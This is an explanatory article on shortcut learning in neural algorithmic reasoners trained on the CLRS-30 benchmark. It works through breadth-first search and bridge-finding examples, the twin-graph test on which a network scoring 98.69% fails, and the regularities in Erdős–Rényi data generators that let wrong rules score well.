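# Shortcut learning in neural algorithmic reasoners: high benchmark scores without executing the algorithm

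## Neural networks trained to execute algorithms, and what counts as a shortcut

A neural algorithmic reasoner is a neural network trained to reproduce the outputs, and often the steps, of a known algorithm such as breadth-first search or insertion sort. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) trained one that scored 98.69% on the field's standard test of finding the bridges in a graph, the edges whose removal splits the graph into more pieces. When they built the test graphs another way, the same network failed on nearly all of them.

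The network had apparently learned a regularity in the benchmark's graphs and used it in place of the algorithm. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. They also use the word more loosely for unexpected routes to right answers, so it needs an exact definition. That definition depends on how these networks work and how the benchmark scores them.

### Why train a network to run a known algorithm

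Breadth-first search doesn't require a neural network, since a few lines of code can run it on a graph of any size, with a proof of correctness. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient by one of the researchers who took up the subject in 2019, concedes that no network can outperform the algorithm it imitates. A reviewer of the author's work was "just not sure that this research should even exist".

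The essay mainly replies that real data must be simplified before an algorithm can use it. A shortest-path algorithm, for example, needs one number for each road, so somebody has to reduce noisy, incomplete traffic data to that number first. If the number is wrong, the algorithm correctly solves the wrong problem. Training a second network to predict the number does not remove the difficulty, because everything known about a road must still pass through a single value. The essay therefore proposes replacing the algorithm with a network that has learned its steps and can apply them to richer descriptions of each road.

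Speed is another reason to train neural networks to execute algorithms. A neural network trained to configure computer networks was in some cases over 490 times faster than the best earlier solver, though it made occasional errors (it satisfied over 90% of the constraints on average). Algorithms are also convenient for studying neural networks. As Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) point out in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, researchers can generate as much data as they like, control its difficulty, and compare a trained model with a target function they know completely.

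An algorithm works on inputs unlike any its inventor looked at, and a network trained to execute it on textbook inputs must keep that generality if it is to work on road maps. A network that matches the algorithm's answers only on one family of random graphs has lost the generality that made it worth training. The essay warns that this easily happens to graph networks, which learn "clever hacks" that fit the training inputs.

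### Breadth-first search on five nodes

An example graph has nodes 1 to 5 and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it, so node 4 has degree 3. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The graph's diameter is the largest such distance, which here is 3, between nodes 1 and 5.

Breadth-first search from node 1 reaches the other nodes in order of distance. For each node, it records a predecessor pointer to the neighbor from which the search arrived.

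| Step | Newly reached | Reached so far (nodes 1 to 5) | Pointers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 2 → 1, 3 → 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 4 → 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 → 4 |

Node 4 could equally point to node 3. Choosing the lower-numbered node in a tie makes the answer unique. By convention, the source points to itself.

Most neural algorithmic reasoners use the encode-process-decode design, which *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019) adopted for graph algorithms. In the version that Mahdavi and colleagues describe for breadth-first search, each node starts with two input features: its position, $(i-1)/n$ for node $i$ out of $n$, and a flag that equals 1 for the source and 0 for every other node. In a five-node graph, the positions are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The encoder, a single linear layer, turns the two features into a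 longer vector.

The processor then updates these vectors by message passing. In one step, every node $i$ with current vector $h_i$ collects a message from each of its neighbors $N(i)$, keeps the largest value in each coordinate, and computes a new vector:

$$m_i = \max_{j \in N(i)} f_m(h_i, h_j), \qquad h_i' = f_r(h_i, m_i).$$

Here $f_m$ and $f_r$ are small trained networks shared across all nodes and steps. Each step takes the encoded input again, along with the current vector. Because the weights do not depend on the size of the graph or the number of steps, the same processor can run for three steps on this graph and for thirty on a larger one.

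This structure suits breadth-first search well. If $r_i$ is 1 for a reached node and 0 otherwise, one step of the search is

$$r_i' = \max\Big(r_i,\ \max_{j \in N(i)} r_j\Big),$$

which says that a node counts as reached once it or any neighbor was reached before. The processor can express this update exactly. Theorists call such a match between a network's structure and an algorithm's structure algorithmic alignment, and they have shown that closer alignment lowers the number of training examples a network needs. It does not compel the network to learn the update, though. Many of the baseline processors on the standard benchmark also pass messages between all pairs of nodes, with the edges of the actual graph supplied as a feature. In such a processor information from node 1 can arrive at node 5 in one step, and nothing in the wiring makes it travel along the path.

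After the last step, the decoder computes a score for every ordered pair of nodes. Node 4 gets five scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The node with the highest probability becomes the predicted predecessor. The output loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct predecessor, here node 2.

So far the training signal comes from final answers alone. A hint is a recorded intermediate state of the reference algorithm that serves as an extra target. For breadth-first search, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, use the set of nodes reached so far, the third column of the table. A further decoder predicts the next row after every processor step, and the total loss, in the form that Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, give,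 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}.$$

The processor also receives the predicted hints as input for the next step. In training, the baselines of Veličković and colleagues replace these predictions with the true hints half the time, to keep early mistakes from disrupting the rest of the trajectory (the sequence of intermediate states on one input). At test time, the network uses only its own predictions.

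Veličković and colleagues added hints, which are an algorithm's intermediate states, because a small set of inputs and outputs may not identify a single algorithm. For example, every correct sorting algorithm returns the same sorted list, but the intermediate states differ between algorithms. The evidence is mixed on whether training on hints makes a network follow the algorithm.

### What CLRS-30 contains

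Veličković and colleagues published the CLRS-30 benchmark so that research groups, which had each been generating their own data, could compare results. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The benchmark contains 30 of the 94 algorithms and data structures in the book, including ones for sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. It leaves out problems with no known efficient solution, tasks whose answer is a number, and algorithms that allocate new memory as they run. It represents every task as a graph. In sorting, for example, each list element is a node, and the answer is a set of pointers that gives the order.

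Each algorithm has 1,000 training trajectories and 32 validation trajectories on 16-node inputs, and 32 test trajectories on 64-node inputs. (Tasks with a single answer per graph get 64 times as many test inputs, to even out the number of predictions.) A procedure called the generator samples these inputs. For most graph algorithms it draws Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each possible edge is present independently with the same probability $p$, usually 0.5 according to Mahdavi and colleagues. Numerical inputs such as edge weights come from the uniform distribution on (0,1).

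The 16-node validation inputs are in-distribution, since they come from the training generator. The 64-node inputs count as out-of-distribution, but the procedure for generating them differs only in the number of nodes. Properties that depend on size also change. For example, the average degree of an Erdős–Rényi graph is $(n-1)p$, so with $p = 0.5$ it rises from 7.5 to 31.5.

Benchmark scores are micro-averaged F1 scores, which for pointers equal node-level accuracy, the share of nodes predicted correctly. Graph-level accuracy, the share of graphs on which every node is correct, can be far lower. On regular graphs, where all nodes have equal degree, Mahdavi and colleagues measured 99.48% node-level accuracy and 84.93% graph-level accuracy for the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. The test graphs had 32 nodes, and $0.9948^{32}$ is about 0.85, so the gap is roughly what independent errors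 would produce. If errors were independent, 99% node-level accuracy on 64-node graphs would mean a mistake in nearly half of the graphs.

When the benchmark appeared, the best baseline averaged 52.31% over the thirty tasks. Breadth-first search was already at 99.89%, but no baseline scored above 14% on depth-first search. Four years later, most of the room for improvement is gone. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reported an average of 96.64%, and in November 2026 *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reported 97.04% with a separate model for each task and 97.20% with one model for all thirty. With averages this high, it has become more pressing to ask what a high score establishes.

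### An exact definition

The general idea of a shortcut comes from work on image and language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it has learned to use location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller), and no test drawn from the same source can show which one the network learned.

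Geirhos and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to write down the intended rule for images. For algorithms it is possible, so a shortcut can be defined more precisely. Let $A$ be the algorithm, $D$ the set of all inputs it handles, and $P$ the probability distribution from which the generator samples. A learned function $f$ is a shortcut if it agrees with $A$ on nearly all inputs drawn from $P$ but disagrees with $A$ on some recognizable class of other inputs in $D$. Without the requirement of a recognizable class, almost every trained network would count as a shortcut, because a single isolated input on which two scores happen to fall in the wrong order would be enough.

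The node-level test score is an estimate of an expectation over the generator:

$$S_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)_i = A(x)_i\}\right].$$

Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which $f$ and $A$ disagree. Every input outside $B$ contributes a full score, so $S_P(f) \ge 1 - P(B)$, and the expected graph-level score is exactly $1 - P(B)$. The bound depends only on the probability of $B$ under the generator, not on how many inputs $B$ contains or how important they are. With a test set of 32 inputs, the chance that at least one falls in $B$ is at most $32 \cdot P(B)$.

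A worked case shows how small this can get. Let $f$ run breadth-first search correctly for two steps and then stop, leaving every node that it has not reached pointing to itself, as the benchmark does for nodes that cannot be reached at all. Suppose the generator draws Erdős–Rényi graphs with $p = 0.5$. A given node lies more than two edges from the source if it is not a neighbor of the source, which has probability 1/2, and if none of the other $n-2$ nodes is a neighbor of both, which has probability $(3/4)^{n-2}$. The expected number of such nodes in a graph is therefore

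$$(n-1)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{n-2}.$$

At $n = 64$ this is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, so fewer than one test graph in a million contains a node that the two-step rule gets wrong. The chance that a set of 32 graphs includes such a graph is about 1 in 55,000. Yet the rule fails on the five-node graph above. Node 5 is three edges from the source, so the rule leaves it pointing to itself instead of to node 4. Node-level accuracy on that graph is therefore 80%, and graph-level accuracy is zero.

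At $n = 16$ the same formula gives 0.13, so as many as 130 of 1,000 training graphs may contain a node that counts against the rule. Training would therefore put some pressure on a network to abandon the rule, but the larger test graphs, which are supposed to be harder, would almost never count against it. The calculation only concerns what the score can detect, not whether gradient descent would ever settle on a rule like this one.

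Mahdavi and colleagues observe that with $p = 0.5$, every graph on a given set of numbered nodes is equally likely. Trees, chains and road networks make up a tiny share of all possible graphs, so in practice a uniform sample never includes one.

### Wrong rules, other procedures and plain failures

A wrong rule that scores well, such as the two-step search, is a shortcut. Shortcuts are often heuristics, simple rules that are frequently right, such as guessing the answer from node degrees. A heuristic is harmless as part of a correct procedure but becomes a shortcut when it replaces the algorithm.

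A network may also compute the right answer by a procedure other than the reference algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found signs of this in the CLRS-30 baseline for insertion sort. They took the network's internal vectors after each step and passed them through the decoder that normally reads only the final state. For 32 of 64 lists, the decoded result was already fully sorted at step 4, whereas the reference algorithm never finished before step 14. They call this a shortcut, but a list sorted early is still sorted correctly, so under the definition above the procedure would count as one only if it returned wrong orders on some class of lists. They also caution that an early decode does not show which sorting procedure the network implements. The benchmark's reference trajectory itself differs from textbook insertion sort, because Veličković and colleagues compressed the search for the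 right slot into a single step, since a graph network can inspect all positions at once.

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) distinguish effectiveness, which is how often a model's outputs are right, from faithfulness, which is how closely its internal mechanism resembles the reference algorithm. A model executes an algorithm faithfully if it computes the answer through the same intermediate states, which is a stronger requirement than correctness. Faithful execution is also hard to establish. Yu and colleagues found that their model's internal states lined up with the reference trajectory on the maximum-subarray task, but they add that this does not by itself prove faithful execution.

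Whether a different procedure gives wrong answers depends on the domain $D$. On trees, breadth-first and depth-first search return the same pointers, because each node has only one path back to the root. A network that had learned depth-first search would therefore return correct breadth-first pointers on trees. The five-node graph contains a cycle, and depth-first search goes from 1 to 2 to 4 and then to 3. Node 3 then points to 4 instead of 1, so the same network gives a wrong answer.

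Failure on larger inputs can have causes other than a shortcut. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network that executed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs, but it failed on the subgraph formed by the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. The graph was no bigger than before, but the position features now ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to 1, and the network could not compare numbers so close together. This could also be described as reliance on a regularity, the fixed spacing of 1/16, but it differs in practice because the benchmark's own 64-node test reveals it, since every larger graph has narrower spacing.

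Failures that appear only far beyond the benchmark are harder to classify. The Bellman–Ford answers in the official test are between 4 and 7 edges deep. Mohsenvand ran the blocks trained for that task, from the series that averages 97.04%, on a road map of 250 towns, the most remote of which is 63 roads from the starting point. Blocks from three training runs got 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 predecessors right. Taken literally, the definition makes this a shortcut, because the blocks agree almost perfectly with the algorithm on the generator's inputs and disagree with it on a recognizable class of others. But every wrong answer concerned a town at least 27 roads away, while no training graph can be more than 15 deep. The blocks worked well past their training range before failing, which looks more like a correct update whose small errors accumulate than like a wrong rule. Najafgholizadeh and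 Afsharchi describe a related breakdown in networks that had reproduced every training hint.

The most informative check changes only the structure of the inputs and keeps them about as small and shallow as the training inputs. Little error accumulates on such inputs, and a different but correct procedure still gives right answers, but a wrong rule such as the two-step search can fail on a graph of five nodes.

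## The bridge-finding test: 98.69% on the benchmark, 0.70% on new graphs

Mahdavi and colleagues ran a similar check on bridge finding. They gave their high-scoring network a thousand pairs of new graphs, with the two graphs in each pair differing by only one edge. The network answered correctly for both graphs in seven pairs. To interpret this result, we need to know how an algorithm finds a bridge and which kinds of bridge a random graph contains.

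### How depth-first search finds a bridge

A bridge is an edge whose removal splits the graph. Bridges are the edges that lie on no cycle, since the rest of a cycle would still connect the edge's two endpoints. In the five-node graph used earlier, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, the only bridge is 4–5, because the other four edges form a cycle.

One could delete each edge in turn and see whether the graph falls apart. The textbook method gets every answer from a single depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. The search gives each node $v$ a number $d(v)$ in order of arrival, and the edges along which it arrives at new nodes form a tree. Each node also gets a low value, $\mathrm{low}(v)$. This is the smallest arrival number among $v$, the nodes below $v$ in the tree, and any node that one of these can reach through a single edge outside the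 tree. If the search came to $v$ from $u$, the edge between them is a bridge exactly when

$$\mathrm{low}(v) > d(u).$$

In that case no other edge leads from $v$, or from anything below it, back to $u$ or to an earlier node. On the five-node graph, starting from node 1 and trying lower-numbered neighbors first, the search gives these values:

| Node $v$ | Came from $u$ | $d(v)$ | $\mathrm{low}(v)$ | Is the edge $u$–$v$ a bridge? |
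|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No, 1 is not above 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | No, 1 is not above 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | No, 1 is not above 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes, 5 is above 3 |

Node 3 has an edge to node 1 that the search did not use, so its low value is 1, and nodes 4 and 2 inherit that value.

Whether an edge is a bridge can therefore depend on another edge far away. Suppose one triangle has nodes 1, 2 and 3, another has nodes 4, 5 and 6, and the edge 3–4 joins them. A search from node 1 visits the nodes in numerical order. Node 4 gets the low value 4, which is above 3, so 3–4 is a bridge. If we add the edge 1–6, the search visits the nodes in the same order, but node 6 can now reach node 1, and the value 1 passes up through node 5 to node 4. The edge 3–4 is no longer a bridge, although the neighbors of nodes 3 and 4 haven't changed. A network that judges an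 edge only by its two endpoints and their degrees would give 3–4 the same answer in both graphs.

### The network and its benchmark score

When Veličković and colleagues introduced the benchmark, their best baseline, trained with hints on 1,000 graphs, scored 72.69% on this task. Mahdavi and colleagues dropped the hints, trained on 100,000 graphs of 16 nodes, and combined two processors. One is the message-passing processor from the breadth-first search example. The other turns each edge of the graph into a node in a new graph, where two nodes are neighbors if the original edges share an endpoint. It passes information between neighbors using attention, the learned weighting that transformers use. The combined processor runs for 32 steps and averages the two results after each one.

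On the 64-node test graphs, the message-passing processor alone scored 89.17% and the attention-based one 85.22%. Averaging the two processors gave 98.69%, with little variation between three training runs. The rise from the old baseline's 72.69% is hard to attribute to any one change, since the training set, the hints and the processor all differ. Removing only the hints lowered the old baseline's score to 30.36%.

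The network decides whether each edge is a bridge. The F1 score combines the share of reported bridges that are real with the share of real bridges that the network reports. Always answering "no" would score zero, however rare bridges are. A score of 98.69% means the network found nearly all the bridges in the test graphs and mislabeled few other edges as bridges.

Mahdavi and colleagues then found that most of those bridges lay on chains that branch off a single connected component, like the edge 4–5 in the five-node graph. A much simpler rule than depth-first search finds these bridges. It deletes any node that has only one edge, reports that edge as a bridge, and repeats until no such node remains. The rule never reports a false bridge, and it misses only bridges with a cycle on both sides. On the five-node graph, it deletes node 5, stops at the cycle and has the right answer. On the two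 triangles, it finds nothing to delete and misses the bridge 3–4.

Nobody has shown that the network learned this deletion rule. But the rule would get a perfect score without checking for cycles on graphs whose bridges all lie on chains.

### Where the bridges in a random graph lie

A short calculation shows why the benchmark's graphs contain so few bridges of the harder kind. Take an Erdős–Rényi graph with $n$ nodes and edge probability $p$, and divide the nodes into a group of $k$ and a group of $n-k$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the first group and $k(n-k)$ possible edges between the two. The expected number of divisions with exactly one edge across is

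$$\binom{n}{k}\,k(n-k)\,p\,(1-p)^{k(n-k)-1}.$$

In a connected graph, every bridge corresponds to one such division. The formula also counts some divisions of disconnected graphs, and it counts each even division twice, so for large $k$ it overstates the number of bridges. For 64 nodes it gives:

| Edge probability $p$ | One node against 63 | 32 nodes against 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.4 | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ |
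| 0.1 | 0.59 | $3 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| 0.2 | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-79}$ |

The difference comes from the exponent. Cutting off one node requires 62 possible edges to be absent, while separating two halves requires 1,023. There are far more ways to choose the halves than to choose one node, but not nearly enough to offset the additional missing edges.

It is unclear which row describes the benchmark. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training graphs for this task used $p = 0.2$ instead of the usual 0.5, to avoid very long trajectories. If the 64-node test graphs had the same density, a set of 32 would be expected to contain about 0.025 edges to single-edge nodes. The test set would then very probably contain no bridges, and so none of the chains that Mahdavi and colleagues describe. The test graphs must therefore have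 been sparser, but it is uncertain by how much. The contrast between the columns holds at all three densities. Even at $p = 0.05$, bridges to a single node outnumber bridges between equal halves by more than 5,000 to 1.

The deletion rule can also fail on smaller structures, the smallest of which is a triangle joined to the rest of the graph by one edge. In 64-node graphs, the expected number of these triangles is about four per million graphs at $p = 0.1$ and about four per thousand at $p = 0.05$. They are more common in the 16-node training graphs. At $p = 0.2$ the expected number is about 0.007 per graph, or roughly 700 in the training set of 100,000, alongside some 200,000 edges to single-edge nodes. About 120 of the training graphs would consist of two connected groups of eight with one edge between them. So the training data did include cases where the rule fails, but they were rare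 enough that a network could ignore them with little effect on its training loss. The rule would hardly ever fail on the test graphs, and neither would the two-step search in the previous section.

### A thousand pairs of twin graphs

To test the network on the harder kind of bridge, Mahdavi and colleagues constructed pairs of graphs. For the first graph in each pair, they generated two Erdős–Rényi graphs, which they call communities, and joined them with one random edge, which is a bridge. In the twin graph they added a second random edge between the communities. This provides another way across, so the original edge is no longer a bridge. The two triangles are a small example of such a pair.

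The network had to classify only the original connecting edge, and a pair counted as correct only if the network answered "bridge" for one graph and "not a bridge" for the other. Bridges inside the communities did not count, because most of them would have been easy ones. Coin flips would get both graphs right a quarter of the time. The network got both right in 7 of 1,000 pairs, or 0.70%.

Guessing by coin flip would get both answers right in about 250 of a thousand pairs, and nearly always in between 210 and 290, so bad luck cannot explain a result of seven. The network probably did worse than chance because it nearly always gave both twins the same answer. The correct answers within a pair are opposite, so any rule that treats the twins alike gets exactly one of them right. This is an inference, since Mahdavi and colleagues report only the number of fully correct pairs. They also say the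 network failed to detect the bridge between the communities, which suggests that it usually answered "not a bridge" for both twins.

If that happened in all 993 failed pairs, the network was right on 1,007 of the 2,000 individual graphs, or about 50%, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. The 0.70% score on pairs therefore doesn't show that the network did worse than guessing on individual graphs.

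Random guessing could produce the seven successes, so they don't show that the network sometimes noticed the second edge. A rule that ignores the graph and answers "bridge" at random with probability $q$ gets a pair right with probability $q(1-q)$. That is 25% when $q$ is one half, and 0.7%, the same as the network's score, when $q$ is 0.007.

The pairing exposes this. If Mahdavi and colleagues had used only graphs with a single connecting edge, a network could have passed by answering "bridge" for every edge between two communities. With only the twins, which have two connecting edges, a network could have scored 100% by always answering "not a bridge".

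### How far the result reaches

The new graphs differ from the training graphs in more than the position of their bridges. A random graph of 16 nodes seldom consists of two separate communities, so the network may have failed because the whole input was unfamiliar, which could have pushed its internal values into a range that training never covered. Size alone is an unlikely cause, since the network did well on 64-node graphs in the benchmark, although Mahdavi and colleagues don't state how large or dense the communities were. A lack of processing steps is also unlikely, since a message can travel along 32 edges in 32 steps and most random graphs are far fewer than 32 edges across.

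The network's score on the easy bridges inside the communities could have helped settle this. If the network still found them while missing the connecting edge, general confusion would be a poor explanation. Mahdavi and colleagues excluded these bridges from the count and report no score for them.

By the definition in the previous section, the network had learned a shortcut whichever explanation is right, since pairs of communities joined by one or two edges are a recognizable class of inputs. But the experiment does not identify the network's rule, which may have been to delete chains, compare degrees, or combine several weak cues. One of the original baselines suggests that the small graphs are easy. Veličković and colleagues tested a processor in which each node receives messages only from itself, and it scored 99.36% on the 16-node validation graphs. It scored only 32.43% on the 64-node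 test graphs, so the later network, which scored 98.69%, used a different rule.

It is also a single experiment on one task and one kind of network, and it is not entirely clear which version of the network was tested. Besides the version that scored 98.69%, Mahdavi and colleagues trained one with randomly spaced position features, which scored 97.05%. When they describe the twin test, they refer to the second version's results but give the score as 98%. The two scores are so close that this hardly affects the conclusion.

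A network trained with hints might behave differently, because the hints for this task record the steps of a depth-first search. Ibarz and colleagues trained one on graphs of varying density, and it reached 93.99% on bridges. But they tested it only on larger graphs with the benchmark's own settings, so its score doesn't show whether it learned the algorithm or a shortcut. The high benchmark averages of the 2026 models don't show this either.

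The problem seems to extend beyond bridge finding. Finding articulation points, the nodes whose removal splits a graph, has the same weakness, because in random graphs most of these nodes also lie along a chain or where one begins. Mahdavi and colleagues left both tasks out of their experiments on regular graphs because keeping "cheating solutions" from succeeding would have required more complicated sampling and scoring. In *Beyond Erdos-Renyi*, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested a leading model on other families of graphs and concluded that the field relied too heavily on Erdős–Rényi graphs to judge generalization. They also found that getting a model to work on every family was not trivial.

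Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, cite the bridge experiment as evidence that a network with an almost perfect test score can still rely on "implicit dependencies between train and test data" instead of executing the algorithm. The twin graphs show that this network was not executing a general bridge-finding algorithm, because such an algorithm would have given the twins different answers. The dependency is inferred from where the benchmark's bridges lie. The inference is plausible because the same generator produces the training and test graphs, with easy bridges in both and almost none of the kind that the network missed.

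## Regularities that data generators put into training and test inputs

The position of the bridges is one of several regularities in CLRS-30 inputs that could let a network learn a wrong rule, but their presence isn't evidence that any network did. Showing that a network relies on a regularity requires changing it while holding everything else fixed, and finding that the answers get worse. Most of the regularities below haven't been tested this way.

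If a regularity holds at both 16 and 64 nodes, the benchmark score cannot show whether a model uses a rule based on it. If it holds only at 16 nodes, using such a rule lowers the score, but the score alone does not show why.

### Degrees and edge counts

Node degrees in an Erdős–Rényi graph stay close to their mean of $(n-1)p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(n-1)p(1-p)}$. With $p = 0.5$, the degree is 7.5 ± 1.9 in graphs of 16 nodes and 31.5 ± 4.0 in graphs of 64. The number of edges varies even less relative to its mean, at 60 ± 5 in the smaller graphs and 1,008 ± 22 in the larger ones. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that such a generator needs many samples to produce varied graphs, and more as the graphs grow.

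Some cases are rare in training and absent from the test. In breadth-first search, a node with no edges should end up pointing to itself, because the search never reaches it. At $n = 16$ about one graph in 2,000 has such a node, so the original training set of 1,000 graphs has a 40% chance of containing at least one. At $n = 64$ the expected number per graph is $64/2^{63}$, which is effectively zero, so a network that never learned to handle unreachable nodes would lose no points on the test.

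A narrow range of node degrees can also make a fixed weight threshold work. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes, and on 32 nodes it has 31 edges. That is nearly half of the graph's 64 edges if every node has degree 4, but less than a quarter of its 128 edges if every node has degree 8. A rule that keeps every edge below a certain weight could do fairly well at degree 4 but would keep far too many edges at degree 8.

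Mahdavi and colleagues trained on 32-node graphs of degree 4 and tested on 32-node graphs of degree 8. They also ran an experiment that kept the degree at 4 and increased the number of nodes from 16 in training to 32 in testing.

| Task | Only the degree changes | Only the size changes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.00% | 99.92% |
| Depth-first search | 98.91% | 81.76% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 85.72% | 95.33% |
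| Minimum spanning tree (Kruskal) | 51.69% | 61.66% |
| All-pairs shortest paths (Floyd–Warshall) | 51.98% | 64.51% |

The spanning-tree and all-pairs networks evidently depend on something that varies with degree. The experiment does not establish that this is a weight threshold, because doubling the degree also shortens the paths and lowers the total weight of the lightest ones. The networks also trained on regular graphs rather than on graphs from the benchmark's own generator.

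### Dense random graphs are shallow

The calculation in the opening section concerned nodes more than two edges from the source at $p = 0.5$. For all $\binom{n}{2}$ pairs of nodes and any $p$, the expected number of pairs more than two edges apart is

$$\binom{n}{2}(1-p)(1-p^2)^{n-2}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ this gives $120 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.75^{14} \approx 1.1$ at 16 nodes and $2{,}016 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.75^{62} \approx 0.00002$ at 64. The formula also counts pairs with no path between them. Other densities behave very differently:

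| Edge probability $p$ | 16 nodes | 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.00002 |

At the benchmark's usual density, larger graphs are shallower. A sparser generator would immediately expose the two-step rule, and newer collections such as *SALSA-CLRS* emphasize sparse inputs more.

This regularity mostly concerns breadth-first search. Depth-first search on a dense graph follows one long path through most of the nodes. With edge weights, the path with the lowest total weight often uses several light edges instead of one heavy edge, so the benchmark's Bellman–Ford answers are 4 to 7 edges deep even though nearly every pair of nodes is within two edges.

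No one has shown that a breadth-first network has learned to stop after two steps, and results on regular graphs offer some evidence against it. If every node has degree 4, at most 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 nodes lie within two edges of the source. On a 32-node graph, the two-step rule would get at most 53% of the nodes right, while the network of Mahdavi and colleagues got 99.92%. But they trained that network on graphs of degree 4, where the rule fails more often. The result shows that the architecture can learn to search further, but leaves open whether it does so when nearly all the training graphs are shallow.

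### Inputs on which two algorithms agree

Breadth-first and depth-first search return the same pointers on trees, so a network trained only on trees could not learn to distinguish the two algorithms. Mahdavi and colleagues raise this as a danger when training data is scarce. The problem hardly affects CLRS-30. There are $16^{14} = 2^{56}$ trees on 16 numbered nodes and $2^{120}$ graphs, so with edge probability $p = 0.5$ the chance of drawing a tree is $2^{-64}$.

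The benchmark includes both Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford for shortest paths, and the two return the same answer whenever no edge weight is negative. They differ, for example, on a graph with directed edges from node 1 to node 2 (weight 2), from node 1 to node 3 (weight 3), and from node 3 to node 2 (weight −2). The shortest path from node 1 to node 2 goes through node 3 and has total weight 1. Dijkstra's algorithm fixes node 2's distance at 2 before it processes the edges out of node 3, so it records the wrong predecessor. Bellman–Ford checks every edge again in each round, so it finds the correct path.

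Veličković and colleagues draw all numerical inputs from the interval (0,1), so edge weights are never negative. A network trained on the Bellman–Ford task could therefore learn to settle nodes permanently, as Dijkstra's algorithm does, and benchmark scores would not reveal it. Mahdavi and colleagues merged the Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra tasks when they dropped the hints, because the inputs and outputs alone did not distinguish them.

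### Evenly spaced positions

The position feature of node $i$ is $(i-1)/n$, so consecutive nodes in a 16-node training graph are always 1/16 apart, and a network can recover a node's number by multiplying its position by 16 and adding 1. This rule fails on graphs of any other size. In a 64-node graph, for example, node 5 has position 1/16, so the rule identifies it as node 2.

The depth-first search network of Mahdavi and colleagues gives direct evidence of reliance on the spacing of the nodes' position values. It was perfect on 16-node graphs but failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, where only that spacing had changed. The size and structure of the input were normal, since any 16 nodes of an Erdős–Rényi graph form another Erdős–Rényi graph with the same $p$. The order of the nodes was also intact, and depth-first search needs only the order from the position values, because it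 always moves to the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbor.

This is the cleanest test in this section, though Mahdavi and colleagues give no score for the failure. The network may have expected a fixed gap, or it may have been unable to compare such close numbers, but in either case its success depended on the training size.

A second result also points to positions. When Mahdavi and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced numbers with the positional encoding that transformers use, in which every index has its own pattern of values, the score for breadth-first search on 64-node graphs fell from 100% to 49.40%. Nodes 17 to 64 had patterns that never occurred in training. Breadth-first search needs positions only to break ties between possible predecessors, but ties are common in dense graphs. About half the nodes are neighbors of the source and have only one correct predecessor, while nearly all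 the others have around 15 to choose from. A network that searched correctly but broke almost every tie wrongly would score about 50%, which fits the result, although nobody has checked which nodes the network got wrong.

For other tasks, the evidence is that the remedy improved scores. In finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, for example, training with randomly spaced positions raised the score from 26.60% to 47.85%.

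The hints can contain a similar regularity. In eleven of the thirty tasks, one hint records the order of the nodes, which is the same for every input and never changes during a run. Ibarz and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to the fixed training values, and they supply the order as an input instead. They do not report a separate test of whether the earlier networks had memorized the order.

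### Pattern lengths and missing ties

In the string-matching tasks, a network must find where a short pattern occurs in a longer text. The original training inputs always combine a 4-letter pattern with a 16-letter text, while the test inputs combine a 16-letter pattern with a 64-letter text. Ibarz and colleagues observe that a network could base all its computations on the training lengths. For example, a rule that compares exactly four letters would ignore three quarters of each test pattern.

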